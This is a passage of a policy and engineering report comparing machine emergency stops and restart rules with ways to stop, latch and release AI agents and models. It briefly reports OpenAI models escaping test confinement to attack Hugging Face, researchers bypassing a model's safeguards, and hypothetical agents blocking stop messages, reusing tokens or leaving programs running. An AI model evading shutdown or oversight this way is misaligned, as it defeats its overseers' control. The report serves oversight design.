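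**Copies and backups.** Engineers design cloud services to survive failures, and the same design can keep a service running after someone tries to stop it. A-Team Insight explains that if one site goes offline, traffic may move to another region and backup systems may start up. Software that manages a service responds to a deliberate stop as it would to any other outage unless its designers have given it a way to distinguish them.

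Data centres have batteries and generators, so disconnecting one from the grid is not enough to shut it down. A shutdown also affects everyone else who uses the building. A-Team Insight lists trading, settlement and compliance systems among the services that may share the same infrastructure. According to Axios, the strongest AI systems run across multiple computers and systems, so there is no single place to disconnect them.

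### Which layers the bills reach

The four capabilities in H.R. 9917, the kill switch bill before the U.S. Congress, mostly fall in the top layers of the table. Stopping inference is a layer of its own. Terminating users' access and suspending it for a particular account, user or pattern of use both belong to the user access layer. The bill does not define the fourth capability, shutting down the system, which could mean anything from ending the running programs to switching off servers in several data centres.

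None of the four expressly covers an agent's credentials, its network connections or its scheduled jobs. The bill's optional graduated measures could cover some of these. A company could arguably comply while its agent's queued payments still went out. A mandate aimed at agents should list each of these separately.

The bill requires the company to preserve the model weights after a shutdown order, so shutting down a model does not delete it. Investigators need the weights as evidence, but someone has to guard the preserved copy.

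In Britain, Sobel's amendment is near the bottom of the table because a minister's direction could cover a whole data centre as well as a single AI system. The resulting regulations could also let officials close the premises or turn systems off themselves if a data-centre operator breached its duties under them, or seemed about to.

A direction about one AI system would do less damage than one about the whole building, but it is harder to carry out. The operator has to know which servers run the system and what else depends on them. A-Team Insight also warns that a domestic order may reach only one part of a service whose controls and backups are in other countries. The American bill has an advantage here because its orders go to the company that runs or offers the model, which may be able to stop it in every region.

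### Stopping an agent that makes payments

Suppose an agent approves a company's payments to suppliers. Copies of it run in three cloud regions, each a group of data centres in a different place, and together they approve 60 payments a minute. Many simple programs take the approved payments from a shared queue and send them to the bank at the same rate. The queue holds 300 payments. Each program has a credential that is valid for an hour, and the bank accepts any credential that has not expired. The company then discovers that the agent is approving forged invoices.

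| Measure taken alone | Further payments sent to the bank |
|---|---|
| Shut down one region | No limit, because the other two take over its work |
| Stop inference in all three regions at once | 300, from the queue |
| Stop issuing new credentials | About 1,800 over the next hour |
| Have the bank refuse the programs' payment instructions within ten seconds | About 10 |

The figure of 1,800 holds if the company issued the current credentials evenly over the past hour. They then expire evenly over the next hour, so the payment rate falls steadily from 60 a minute to zero and averages 30 a minute. Credentials valid for five minutes would reduce the total to 60 × 5 / 2 = 150, but the programs would then depend on the issuing service for new ones every few minutes.

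The company should therefore cut off payments first, either at the bank or at its own gateway that all payments must pass through. It should then freeze the queue, stop the agent in all three regions with automatic restarts disabled, and have other systems refuse the same credentials.

The gateway should refuse new payments but still let staff check and cancel earlier ones. Without that access, the company could not find out what happened to payments the bank was processing when the stop happened. The access should therefore keep working during a stop, like the circuit that keeps a lathe's clamp closed. The bank may be unable to reverse completed payments, in which case the company has to ask the recipients to return the money.

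A company might instead give the agent 30 seconds to finish its current work. If the company checks nothing during that time, it makes the mistake Werner and colleagues warn against with the centrifuge, because the agent could use the time to approve more payments. It would be better for the company to count the unfinished payments every second and cut the connection as soon as the number rises.

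The decision to stop may take longer than any of these measures. Axios reports that since the July 2026 incident, OpenAI has expected its responders to pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the company in this example waited that long, the agent could approve another 1,800 payments.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial firms already have to be able to cut software off at the point where it affects other people. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires a kill function that cancels a firm's unexecuted orders (offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted) at every trading venue to which the firm is connected. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order.

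The losses of the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 show why speed matters. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in a 2013 order against the firm. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

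Knight's staff tried to find and repair the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because the old code then ran on those servers too. They would have done better to block the orders first and look for the fault afterwards.

The European kill function alone would probably not have saved Knight. It cancels unexecuted orders but does not reverse completed trades, and the faulty servers would have kept sending new orders. The Regulation therefore also requires controls that block orders before they reach a venue, and limits that disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member turns it back on.

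Cancelling a trading algorithm's orders resembles cutting power to a motor. The algorithm moves prices through its orders, which go to a known list of venues, and the firm can withdraw them without understanding the fault. A companion regulation, (EU) 2017/584, also requires venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders in certain cases, such as when the firm is technically unable to cancel them itself and asks the venue to do it.

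The likeness ends once a trade has gone through. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions that it had to close in a controlled way. Until it did, they could lose more money as prices moved, just as a raised load can fall after its motor has stopped. AI agents also use a much wider range of systems than trading algorithms do. A trading venue has a standard way to cancel an order, but many of the services an agent uses have no way to withdraw a message or restore a deleted file.

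### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that has published its model weights can close its own service and take down the download page, but the copies people already have don't depend on a single supply that anyone could cut.

Each holder of an open-weight model can still stop their own copy. A lathe manufacturer cannot stop every lathe it has sold either, and doesn't need to, because each lathe has its own stop button. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers may be able to stop it faster than a distant provider could. Open weights are therefore less of an obstacle when the holder wants to stop a malfunctioning model, but they are a serious one when the holder is a criminal or does not know that anything is wrong.

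The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many users rent. An authority could order hosting companies to stop running a particular model, and this would reduce its use without ending it.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. The authorisations would act as a common supply, so whoever controlled them could cut off computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need stronger protection against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips. Chips already sold without the mechanism would continue to work. Withdrawing a chip's authorisation would stop everything running on that chip, including harmless work.

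The US bill leaves some room to deal with published weights. When the Secretary updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, one factor to consider is how developers make their weights available. A new definition could extend the duty to publishers, but it would not give them a way to stop other people's copies.

Some countries may want more copies outside the original developer's control. After the US order of June 2026, a paper promoted by the University of Surrey recommended deploying frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Local deployment would make Britain less vulnerable to an American decision, but it would also prevent an American stop from working on the local copies in a real emergency. A country that follows this advice therefore needs its own stop.

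A mandate can require developers to assess the risks before they publish a model's weights, when they can still withhold the weights. After publication, it can impose the duty to maintain a stop only on those who run or host the copies.

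## Stopping at a distance and when the link fails

A crane operator who walks beside the load may carry a radio controller with a stop button. The button works only if a message reaches the crane, which may not happen if the battery is flat, the operator has walked out of range, or another transmitter drowns out the signal. In a wired stop circuit, a cut cable interrupts the current and stops the machine. A radio link that sends a message only when someone presses "stop" lacks this protection, so the crane keeps moving if the link fails.

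### Running only while a signal arrives

Designers solve this by making the controller transmit all the time and letting the crane move only while it receives the signal. Under IEC 62745, the standard for wireless operator controls, the controller sends a stream of short data packets called frames. Each frame typically contains the machine's address, the operator's commands and a code for detecting errors. The machine's receiver accepts a frame as valid only if the address matches and the error check succeeds. While the operator is not commanding movement, the controller can send neutral frames, which maintain the link without starting anything hazardous.

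If no valid frame arrives within a set time, the receiver switches off its safety outputs and the machine stops. The machine's risk assessment determines this timeout, which should not exceed 0.5 seconds.

A stop caused by silence is called a passive stop. An active stop, in which the controller sends a stop message, is quicker because the receiver does not have to wait for the timeout. Some controllers send the message and then stop transmitting, so the machine stops even if the message gets lost.

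The receiver must not mistake a corrupted frame for a valid one. For safety functions, IEC 62745 therefore limits the expected rate of undetected errors per hour, Λ, to 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function:

Λ = R × ν × b

R is the probability that an error in a frame goes undetected, ν is the number of safety-related messages per hour, and b is the number of receivers. Suppose a controller sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, to one crane. If the specified failure rate is the upper limit for PL c, 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, then Λ must stay below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and R must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹³. An error check that missed one bad frame in a billion would exceed that limit on R by a factor of more than 2,000.

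This calculation covers accidental errors. A draft second edition of IEC 62745, put to a vote that closed in February 2026, adds cybersecurity requirements, with levels of protection against jamming and "record and replay". Jamming blocks the signal, so the machine stops. Replay is more dangerous because an attacker who records valid frames and resends them could keep a machine running after the real controller has stopped transmitting.

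### What the law and the standards require

The 2006 Machinery Directive required wireless machines to stop automatically when they did not receive correct control signals. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires only that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. *Cableless control of machinery* (Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal, 2024), a Dutch industry guideline, quotes both versions. The new wording allows for cases where stopping immediately would be more dangerous, such as when a vehicle loses contact halfway across a railway line. Most manufacturers will probably still fit an automatic stop, because ISO 12100 and IEC 60204-1 both call for one.

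Section 1.2.6 applies the same principle to the power supply and to communication networks. Losing or regaining either one must not create a hazard. If someone has already given a stop command, the failure must not prevent the machine from stopping. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a machine guarded by a light curtain that reports over a factory network must not keep running unprotected when the network fails.

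IEC 60204-1 also requires the system to monitor whether the controller can still control the machine and to show the result, for example with a light. If the signal weakens or the battery runs low, the system must warn the operator before control is lost. If the link fails and stopping at once would be dangerous, the machine may first move to a predetermined state. It must not restart by itself when the link returns.

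### A stop button that may be dead

An earlier edition of IEC 60204-1 did not allow manufacturers to label the stop button on a wireless controller as an emergency stop. Peter Still, a member of the team that maintains the standard, defended the rule in Hoist Magazine. He argued that the trained operator knows which button to press, but a passer-by who sees an accident about to happen does not know whether a controller lying on a bench is switched on or which machine it controls, and could waste vital seconds pressing a dead button. He recommended a red button on a black background, because people worldwide expect a red button on yellow to work every time.

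Some people objected that untrained staff should not be able to trigger an emergency stop, because stopping certain machines this way can be dangerous. But Still replied that such machines are badly designed, because every machine has to be safe when its power fails.

The standards have since become less strict. IEC 62745 lets a wireless controller include a red and yellow emergency stop, provided the function is available at all times. A controller that cannot guarantee this can have a "general safe stop" instead, which latches in the same way but must not have a yellow background. If several controllers are communicating with one machine and someone disables one that has an emergency stop, the machine must stop automatically.

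ISO 13850 deals with the remaining confusion. According to Bastiaans and colleagues, who quote its clauses on portable controls, at least one emergency stop must always be available on the machine, and all emergency stops must be active while a portable controller controls the machine. Besides the illuminated button, manufacturers can use a cover that automatically closes over an inactive button, or provide proper storage for controllers that are not in use. Storage is the cheapest option, but it works only if people put the controller away.

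For hand-held controllers, IFA accepts somewhat less reliable monitoring of an active emergency stop button that fails to light up than of an inactive one that lights up, because the hand-held button supplements the fixed ones and is mainly for the operator. When the system detects either fault, it must trigger the emergency stop.

Stopping a machine from a phone or tablet requires more caution. Bastiaans and colleagues would allow an ordinary phone to order a controlled stop in normal operation, but would not accept it as an emergency stop without extra hardware and verification of the signal. Similarly, an AI company whose staff stop agents from a web page on a laptop can keep the page as a convenient control, but it also needs a fixed control that works when the laptop is offline.

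### Machines with a remote supervisor

The Machinery Regulation distinguishes remote-controlled machines from autonomous ones. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle in a warehouse, can work without an operator's constant involvement. It must perform its safety functions itself, even while someone is giving it orders remotely. Depending on the risk assessment, it must operate in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both.

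Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance. When the function is active, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to any unforeseen or dangerous situation that requires intervention. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time. They may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

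The Regulation allows these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. These conditions make sense for starting, but if they also apply to stopping, a failed camera would prevent a remote stop just when one might be needed. Another rule reduces this risk by requiring that the machine be unable to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The Regulation does not define "active", but a function that can neither deliver an alert nor transmit an order can hardly count as active.

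This rule goes further than a timeout on a stop signal because it makes supervision a condition of operating. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent an agent from running while its activity logs were not reaching the people responsible for it.

### How far a vehicle travels after the link fails

Suppose a remote-controlled vehicle is moving at 1.5 m/s when its link fails. Its timeout is 0.5 seconds, its control system needs another 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it at 1.5 m/s². It travels:

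1.5 × (0.5 + 0.2) + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.05 + 0.75 = 1.8 m

If a stop message arrived, the machine would not have to wait for the timeout, and the stopping distance would fall to 1.05 m. The designer cannot count on the message arriving, so people and obstacles must be at least 1.8 m away, plus a margin.

A shorter timeout reduces the distance but causes more false stops. Suppose the controller sends a frame every 0.05 seconds, or 72,000 an hour, and one frame in ten is lost at random. A timeout of 0.1 seconds expires after two missing frames in a row, and a timeout of 0.5 seconds after ten. If n missing frames in a row trigger a stop, the expected number of false stops per hour is about 72,000 × 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ. Multiplying by 0.9 avoids counting the same run of missing frames more than once.

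| Timeout | Distance travelled after the link fails | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.20 m | About 650 an hour |
| 0.2 s | 1.35 m | 6 or 7 an hour |
| 0.3 s | 1.50 m | One every 15 hours |
| 0.5 s | 1.80 m | One every 18 years |

With the shortest timeout, the vehicle would hardly move. Lengthening the timeout from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds adds 0.3 m to the stopping distance and removes nearly all the false stops.

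Real losses are less evenly spread. If steel shelving blocks the signal for 0.4 seconds on every lap, a vehicle with a 0.3-second timeout will stop there every time. A one-second gap would exceed even the longest timeout in the table, and the factory would need another antenna. The designer can also lower the speed. At 1 m/s with the 0.5-second timeout, the vehicle stops within about 1.03 m.

False stops also create safety risks. An automatic stop can increase the risk if someone does not know why the machine has stopped, as Still pointed out. Workers who lose production to false stops every day may also look for a way to disable the timeout.

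### Permission that expires

The one-minute permits in the earlier example of a coding agent apply the same principle to AI. A short-lived credential, which is a digital token that other systems accept only until a stated time, can do the same job. To stop the agent, the company stops renewing the token. No command has to reach the agent or the computer it runs on, so the stop works even if the agent has blocked the company's messages.

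Suppose a token lasts five minutes and the company renews it every minute. The agent can work through any outage of less than four minutes, but it can also continue for up to five minutes after the last renewal. That allows about 14 more actions at the average pace of OpenAI's models in the July 2026 incident, one action every 22 seconds. A one-minute token renewed every 15 seconds would allow about three more actions, but an outage of just over 45 seconds could stop the agent. Companies can ease this tradeoff by copying the radio controllers that send a stop message before going silent. They can order the receiving systems to reject the token at once, and rely on expiry only for systems the order does not reach.

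The details of IEC 62745 also suggest how the token should work. It should identify one agent, as a frame identifies one machine, so that no other agent can use it. It needs a digital signature that the agent cannot forge. The system that checks the token must be outside the agent's control and have its own reliable clock, because an agent that could set the clock back could reuse an old token indefinitely, much as a recorded frame can be replayed.

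Automatic renewal has the same weakness as a radio controller's steady signal, which shows that the transmitter works but not that the operator is paying attention. If a program renews an agent's token every minute without checking anything, the agent can misbehave for weeks with a valid token. Expiry alone would not have shortened the July incident much, because OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking Hugging Face and had no reason to stop renewing. Asking a person to approve every renewal would not work for long either, because approval would become a habit. It would be better to make renewal depend on evidence of supervision, such as arriving logs and a running monitor.

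The main drawback is that an outage of the token service can stop the agents that rely on it. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If that downtime comes in one-minute interruptions, five-minute tokens will outlast them all. If it comes in a single night, every agent that relies on the service will stop. An attacker could also cause such a stop by blocking the service, much as a jammer stops a crane. A stop would be inconvenient for an agent that summarises documents but could be dangerous for one that helps direct ambulances.

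The rules for wireless machines offer a partial remedy. After two missed renewals, the agent's operator could receive a warning, and the agent's software could refuse new tasks and use the remaining minutes to finish or reverse the current one. These steps correspond to the warning and the predetermined state in IEC 60204-1. Whatever checks the token must still enforce the final deadline, because a faulty agent may ignore the instruction to wind down.

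Expiring permission does not stop copies of a model that can run without it, such as stolen or published weights on a computer that does not check tokens. An agent that has stolen a customer's long-lived password can also keep using it until the agent's own permission to run expires, and anyone else who has the password can use it after that.

### Whether AI mandates cover lost contact

The main AI stop mandates rely on a command to stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act depends on a person interrupting it. Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, a company could have all four required capabilities without an automatic stop when contact is lost, though the Secretary's rule might add one. The secure channels in Sobel's amendment would make a minister's order more likely to arrive, but the amendment doesn't specify what happens if a channel fails.

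A mandate could fill this gap by requiring developers to use a risk assessment to set the longest time a system may operate without contact with the people responsible for it. Developers would also have to make the system reach a safe state within that time. The limit might be minutes for a coding agent with internet access and much longer for a system that sorts photographs. The outcome-based wording in Section 1.2.1 is a better model than the 2006 Directive's automatic stop, because some AI services would do more harm by stopping immediately. But that wording gives developers more room to argue that their system should keep running, so an assessor should test the claim by cutting the connection.

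## Restarting after a stop

Machinery law requires separate human actions to release an emergency stop and to start the machine again, because someone may still be in danger after the machine halts. If a packaging line catches a worker's sleeve and a colleague hits the emergency stop, the worker is still caught in the halted line. Restarting it then could cause a worse injury than the one the stop prevented.

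### From the pressed button to the restart

The emergency stop button latches, so whoever pressed it can let go and run to help. While the stop lasts, the emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, does not allow any start command to affect the stopped operations. Otherwise, someone at another panel who wondered why the line was quiet could restart it.

IDEC quotes a clause of ISO 13850 that requires a machine's instructions to tell users to inspect the machine after an emergency stop and find the cause before they release the button. Without an inspection, a broken guard that caught one worker's sleeve might catch another after the restart.

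The 2006 edition of the standard allowed a reset only at the place where someone had triggered the stop, according to an overview of ISO's text. The current edition ties the reset to releasing an emergency stop device. Both rules bring a person to the machine, where they are more likely to notice someone inside than from a distant control room.

Under Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III, releasing the emergency stop button permits a restart but must not cause one. The person releasing it may be within reach of the rollers and could be caught if the line started immediately.

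Starting the machine is the last step. Section 1.2.3 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires someone to operate a start control voluntarily for any start, including a restart after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zones, or the control system must prevent starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for people to get out or prevent the start.

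The start must also be deliberate. The European Commission, in its guide to the 2006 Directive, refers to fatal accidents in which operators fell onto the controls or were pressed against them. It suggests recessing controls, fitting locks or requiring two independent actions.

As an exception, Section 1.2.3 allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention if this does not create a hazard. For example, a packaging line may pause when it runs out of boxes and continue when more arrive. An emergency stop must still latch in this mode.

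### Why a latched stop is not enough for repairs

A latched button does not make it safe to climb into a machine, because a colleague can release it. ISO 13850 notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. ISO 14118 deals with that hazard for people who have to work in danger zones. It covers start-ups caused by the power supply, stored energy such as a compressed spring, and outside influences such as wind. Its measures range from a stop control that holds its command to mechanically disconnecting the drive or immobilising the moving part. It also covers ways to verify that the machine is isolated from its energy supply.

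IDEC points out that the emergency stop standard requires a reset to be intentional but does not require a safeguard against the wrong person doing it. Some factories used buttons that only a key could release. The standard now advises against them, because someone who hits the button in an emergency could injure a hand on a key left in it. IDEC recommends buttons that accept padlocks. Each worker who enters the machine adds a personal lock and keeps the key, so nobody can release the stop until the last worker has come out.

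An accident in Alabama shows what can happen without such locks. In June 2016, a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts maker. Regina Elsea, who was 20, went into a robot station with co-workers to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration found that the company had not used the required procedures to keep machinery from starting during servicing and had not provided safety locks. Ajin pleaded guilty to a federal charge in 2020.

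### Why software restarts itself

Engineers who run large online services want failed programs to restart automatically. Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, keeps a set number of copies of a program running across many computers. If one copy ends, Kubernetes normally starts another. If the program keeps failing, Kubernetes keeps trying to restart it but waits longer before each attempt, up to five minutes by default.

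Amazon's queue service hides a task from other programs for 30 seconds by default after one program picks it up, then offers it again unless that program has deleted it. Many AI agents save their progress after each step so a new copy can continue where the old one stopped.

These features can undo a stop within a minute. Suppose an operator stops an agent that is about to pay a forged invoice. The cluster manager starts a new copy, the queue gives it the same invoice, and the new copy reads in the saved notes that the supplier has already been approved. If the first copy had sent the payment but not yet deleted the task from the queue, the second may pay again.

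Requiring a person to approve every restart would be impractical, because individual computers in a large service fail all the time. The exception for machines in automatic mode suggests it would be better to let a program restart automatically after an ordinary crash but not after someone has ordered a stop. For the cluster manager to tell the two apart, the stop has to leave a record that blocks new starts. Repeated crashes should also create such a record, since they may indicate a dangerous fault.

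### What must be held down

A company that wants a stop to latch has to deal with everything that could bring the agent back:

| What could restart the work | What to hold until release |
|---|---|
| The cluster manager replaces copies that have ended | Keep the required number of copies at zero, and block other tools from raising it |
| The queue offers unfinished tasks again | Freeze the queue without deleting its contents |
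| Timers and other programs call the agent | Refuse their requests |
| A new copy loads the agent's saved memory | Block access for new copies, and keep the memory for investigators |
| An employee launches the agent by hand | Refuse the command and show who ordered the stop |
| The stop program itself restarts and forgets the order | Store the order permanently, and treat a missing or damaged record as a stop |

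The second row in particular can go wrong if the company freezes only one of several queues. A more robust design makes every start depend on one record. In the earlier example of a coding agent that needs one-minute permits, the cluster manager could start any number of replacements, but none would get a permit while the stop was latched. The last row would still matter, because a stop program that lost its stop orders after a power cut would issue permits to all the replacements.

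### What to inspect before release

For an AI agent, the inspection should answer at least these questions:

- What caused the stop, and has the company changed anything that would prevent a repeat?
- Are any copies, scheduled jobs or programs written by the agent still running elsewhere?
- Which tasks are half-finished, and which have already had an effect outside the company?
- Do the saved memory and the queue contain instructions that would set off the same behaviour?
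- Does the stop still work, including any part that the agent could have changed?

If the company can't establish whether the agent's saved memory is safe, it should restart the agent without that memory. This loses work, but restoring the memory would also restore any fault saved in it. As with confirming the stop, evidence that the memory is safe should come from outside the agent.

OpenAI's brief pause in its cyber tests in July 2026 illustrates the risk of restarting too early. The models reached the internet again a day after the tests resumed, so whatever OpenAI checked before resuming did not prevent a repeat.

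AI stops could work like IDEC's padlocks, with each party releasing only the stop it applied. If a security team and a customer have each stopped an agent for their own reasons, each should have to release it separately. A manager under pressure to restore the service could then not cancel both stops. But someone may forget to release a stop, so each one should list a reachable contact and a deputy.

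### The withdrawal and return of Fable and Mythos

The US government's action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how a stop and restart can work without an agreed procedure. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both share an underlying model.

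The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence "until further notice" before the company could supply either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the models for Americans, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

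According to Anthropic, the letter did not give details of the security concern. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that other public models could do the same. If so, withdrawing these two may not have reduced the risk much. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring them, and the government did not publish its own assessment.

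The models returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos to a list of government-approved organisations, while reserving the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

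On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had meanwhile trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

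As with a machine, lifting the order permitted a restart, and Anthropic then restored general access to Fable on 1 July. An inspection and a repair aimed at the reported fault preceded the restart.

The terms for lifting the restrictions were much less clear than those for restarting a machine. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no say in either decision. One customer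 with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The case also shows why a release condition should relate to the cause of the stop. Anthropic says that probably no model can perfectly resist such workarounds. If the government had required proof that nobody could bypass Fable's safeguards, the stop might have been permanent. A company can meet a requirement to block the reported technique and pass an independent test, though this will miss a related weakness that nobody has looked for.

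### Restart conditions in the proposals

While the models were offline, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria would restore public access, how long the decision would take and who would make it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Ted Lieu, one of the four, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later, but the bill leaves those questions open for its own shutdown orders.

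The bill before the U.S. Congress requires a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model weights and operating data and to confirm that it has complied, which the Secretary of Homeland Security must then verify. But the bill sets no condition for restarting the system, no end date for the order and no procedure for lifting it. It also does not expressly require the system to stay off after the company confirms the shutdown. A court would probably read the order as lasting until the Secretary withdraws it, but a company could argue otherwise.

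The bill's appeals are a poor substitute for a release procedure. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, which may be enough time to dispute the order but is rarely enough to find and repair a fault. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request that gets no answer counts as refused. The company can also go to court within 60 days, but the court would review the order rather than inspect the repair. The preserved weights and data would help with an inspection, but the bill does not require one.

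Sobel's amendment in Britain comes closer to the machinery sequence. Regulations made under it would have to require incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data centre could resume operations. The amendment does not say who would judge whether the measures were good enough. This condition for restarting applies to the data centre rather than the AI system. If a minister shut down one model while the rest of the building kept running, the operator could argue that the condition did not apply because the data centre had never stopped. The condition also would not clearly prevent the developer from running the same model in another data centre.

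Article 14 of the AI Act has no rule on restarting a system. Drafters could add the machinery rule to all three texts, so that a stop lasts until someone deliberately releases it. For a stop ordered by a government, the text should also name who can release it, require the order to identify the problem to be fixed, and set a deadline for deciding whether to release the stop once the company submits evidence of a repair.

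## Regulating safety functions that are software or that learn

The safety controllers that standards bodies began to accept in the 2000s run a fixed program, so an assessor can work out what they will do. A camera system that recognises people is harder to check because its developers train a model on many images, and nobody writes down the rules it uses to tell a worker from a coat on a hook. Some systems also keep learning after the sale, so a detector that guards a robot may behave differently months after purchase. The Machinery Regulation adds rules for safety software and for machines that learn.

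### Software as a safety component

Under Article 3(3) of the European Union's Regulation, a separately sold program that performs a safety function can be a safety component only if the machine can work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A program that stops a robot's arm when someone comes near qualifies, but one that moves the arm doesn't, because the robot is useless without it.

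Item 18 in Annex II, a list of examples, is "software ensuring safety functions". A company that sells such a program has the same basic duties as one that sells a light curtain. It must assess the risks, compile technical documentation and affix the CE marking. If an authority needs the source code or programming logic to check compliance, the company must provide it on a reasoned request. When a machine builder writes the program and sells it as part of the machine, these duties cover the whole machine.

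Annex I determines whether a product needs an outside assessor, and being software is not enough by itself to require one. The annex has a Part A and a less strict Part B. Emergency stop devices appear in neither, so a maker of emergency stop buttons can assess its own product. Safety controllers fall under Part B as "logic units to ensure safety functions".

### Why learning safety functions need an outside assessor

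Part A has six categories. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether the manufacturer sells them separately (item 5) or builds them into a machine (item 6). For all six, Article 25(2) requires assessment by a notified body, which can examine the design and a specimen, approve and monitor the manufacturer's full quality system, or check each unit. For a built-in system, the body assesses only that system, not the rest of the machine. Buying a component that has already passed does not oblige a machine builder to get a second assessment.

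The European Union gives its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory part of the Regulation. These systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, which might make harm considerably more likely and more severe.

Article 6(7) sets the general test for Part A. A category must present a serious inherent potential risk, judged by the probability and severity of harm, and meet at least one of these conditions:

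- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements.
- Similar serious or fatal accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after protective measures.
- Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and inspections have not led to major improvements.
- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new type of machine or technology.

Learning systems meet the first and last conditions, neither of which requires a record of accidents. This is a useful precedent for AI, because legislators who rely on accident statistics can't act until accidents have happened. The Commission can also relax the rule if good standards and reliable assessment methods appear, by moving a category to Part B, where manufacturers who follow the standards may assess their own products.

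### Whether a frozen model counts

Most machine-learning models stop learning before they are sold. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and experts disagree about whether the term covers these models.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the rules for safety functions that learn also cover systems that have finished training, because those systems acquired their behaviour by learning, whenever that happened. Launer and Karrasch (2026) exclude such systems in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, also excludes them in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026).

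The narrow reading fits the words better, because if every trained model were self-evolving, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". But the recitals give some support to Intertek's reading. They exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and a neural network is not programmed in the usual sense. A frozen network can also be as opaque as one that is still learning. Intertek would gain business from its interpretation, but so would the companies behind TÜV AI.Lab.

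Official guidance may not settle the question soon, and the Commission's guide would not bind courts even once finished. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, whose experts are drafting the guide, noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). In November 2026, IBF Solutions reported that the group had still not fully approved its text on these functions.

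### What Annex III requires of machines that learn

Part B of Annex III requires the manufacturer to assess hazards that could arise from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. For example, a robot designed to learn faster routes will foreseeably try routes closer to people. The manufacturer has to deal with that hazard before selling the robot, along with any foreseeable hazards from software updates it already plans.

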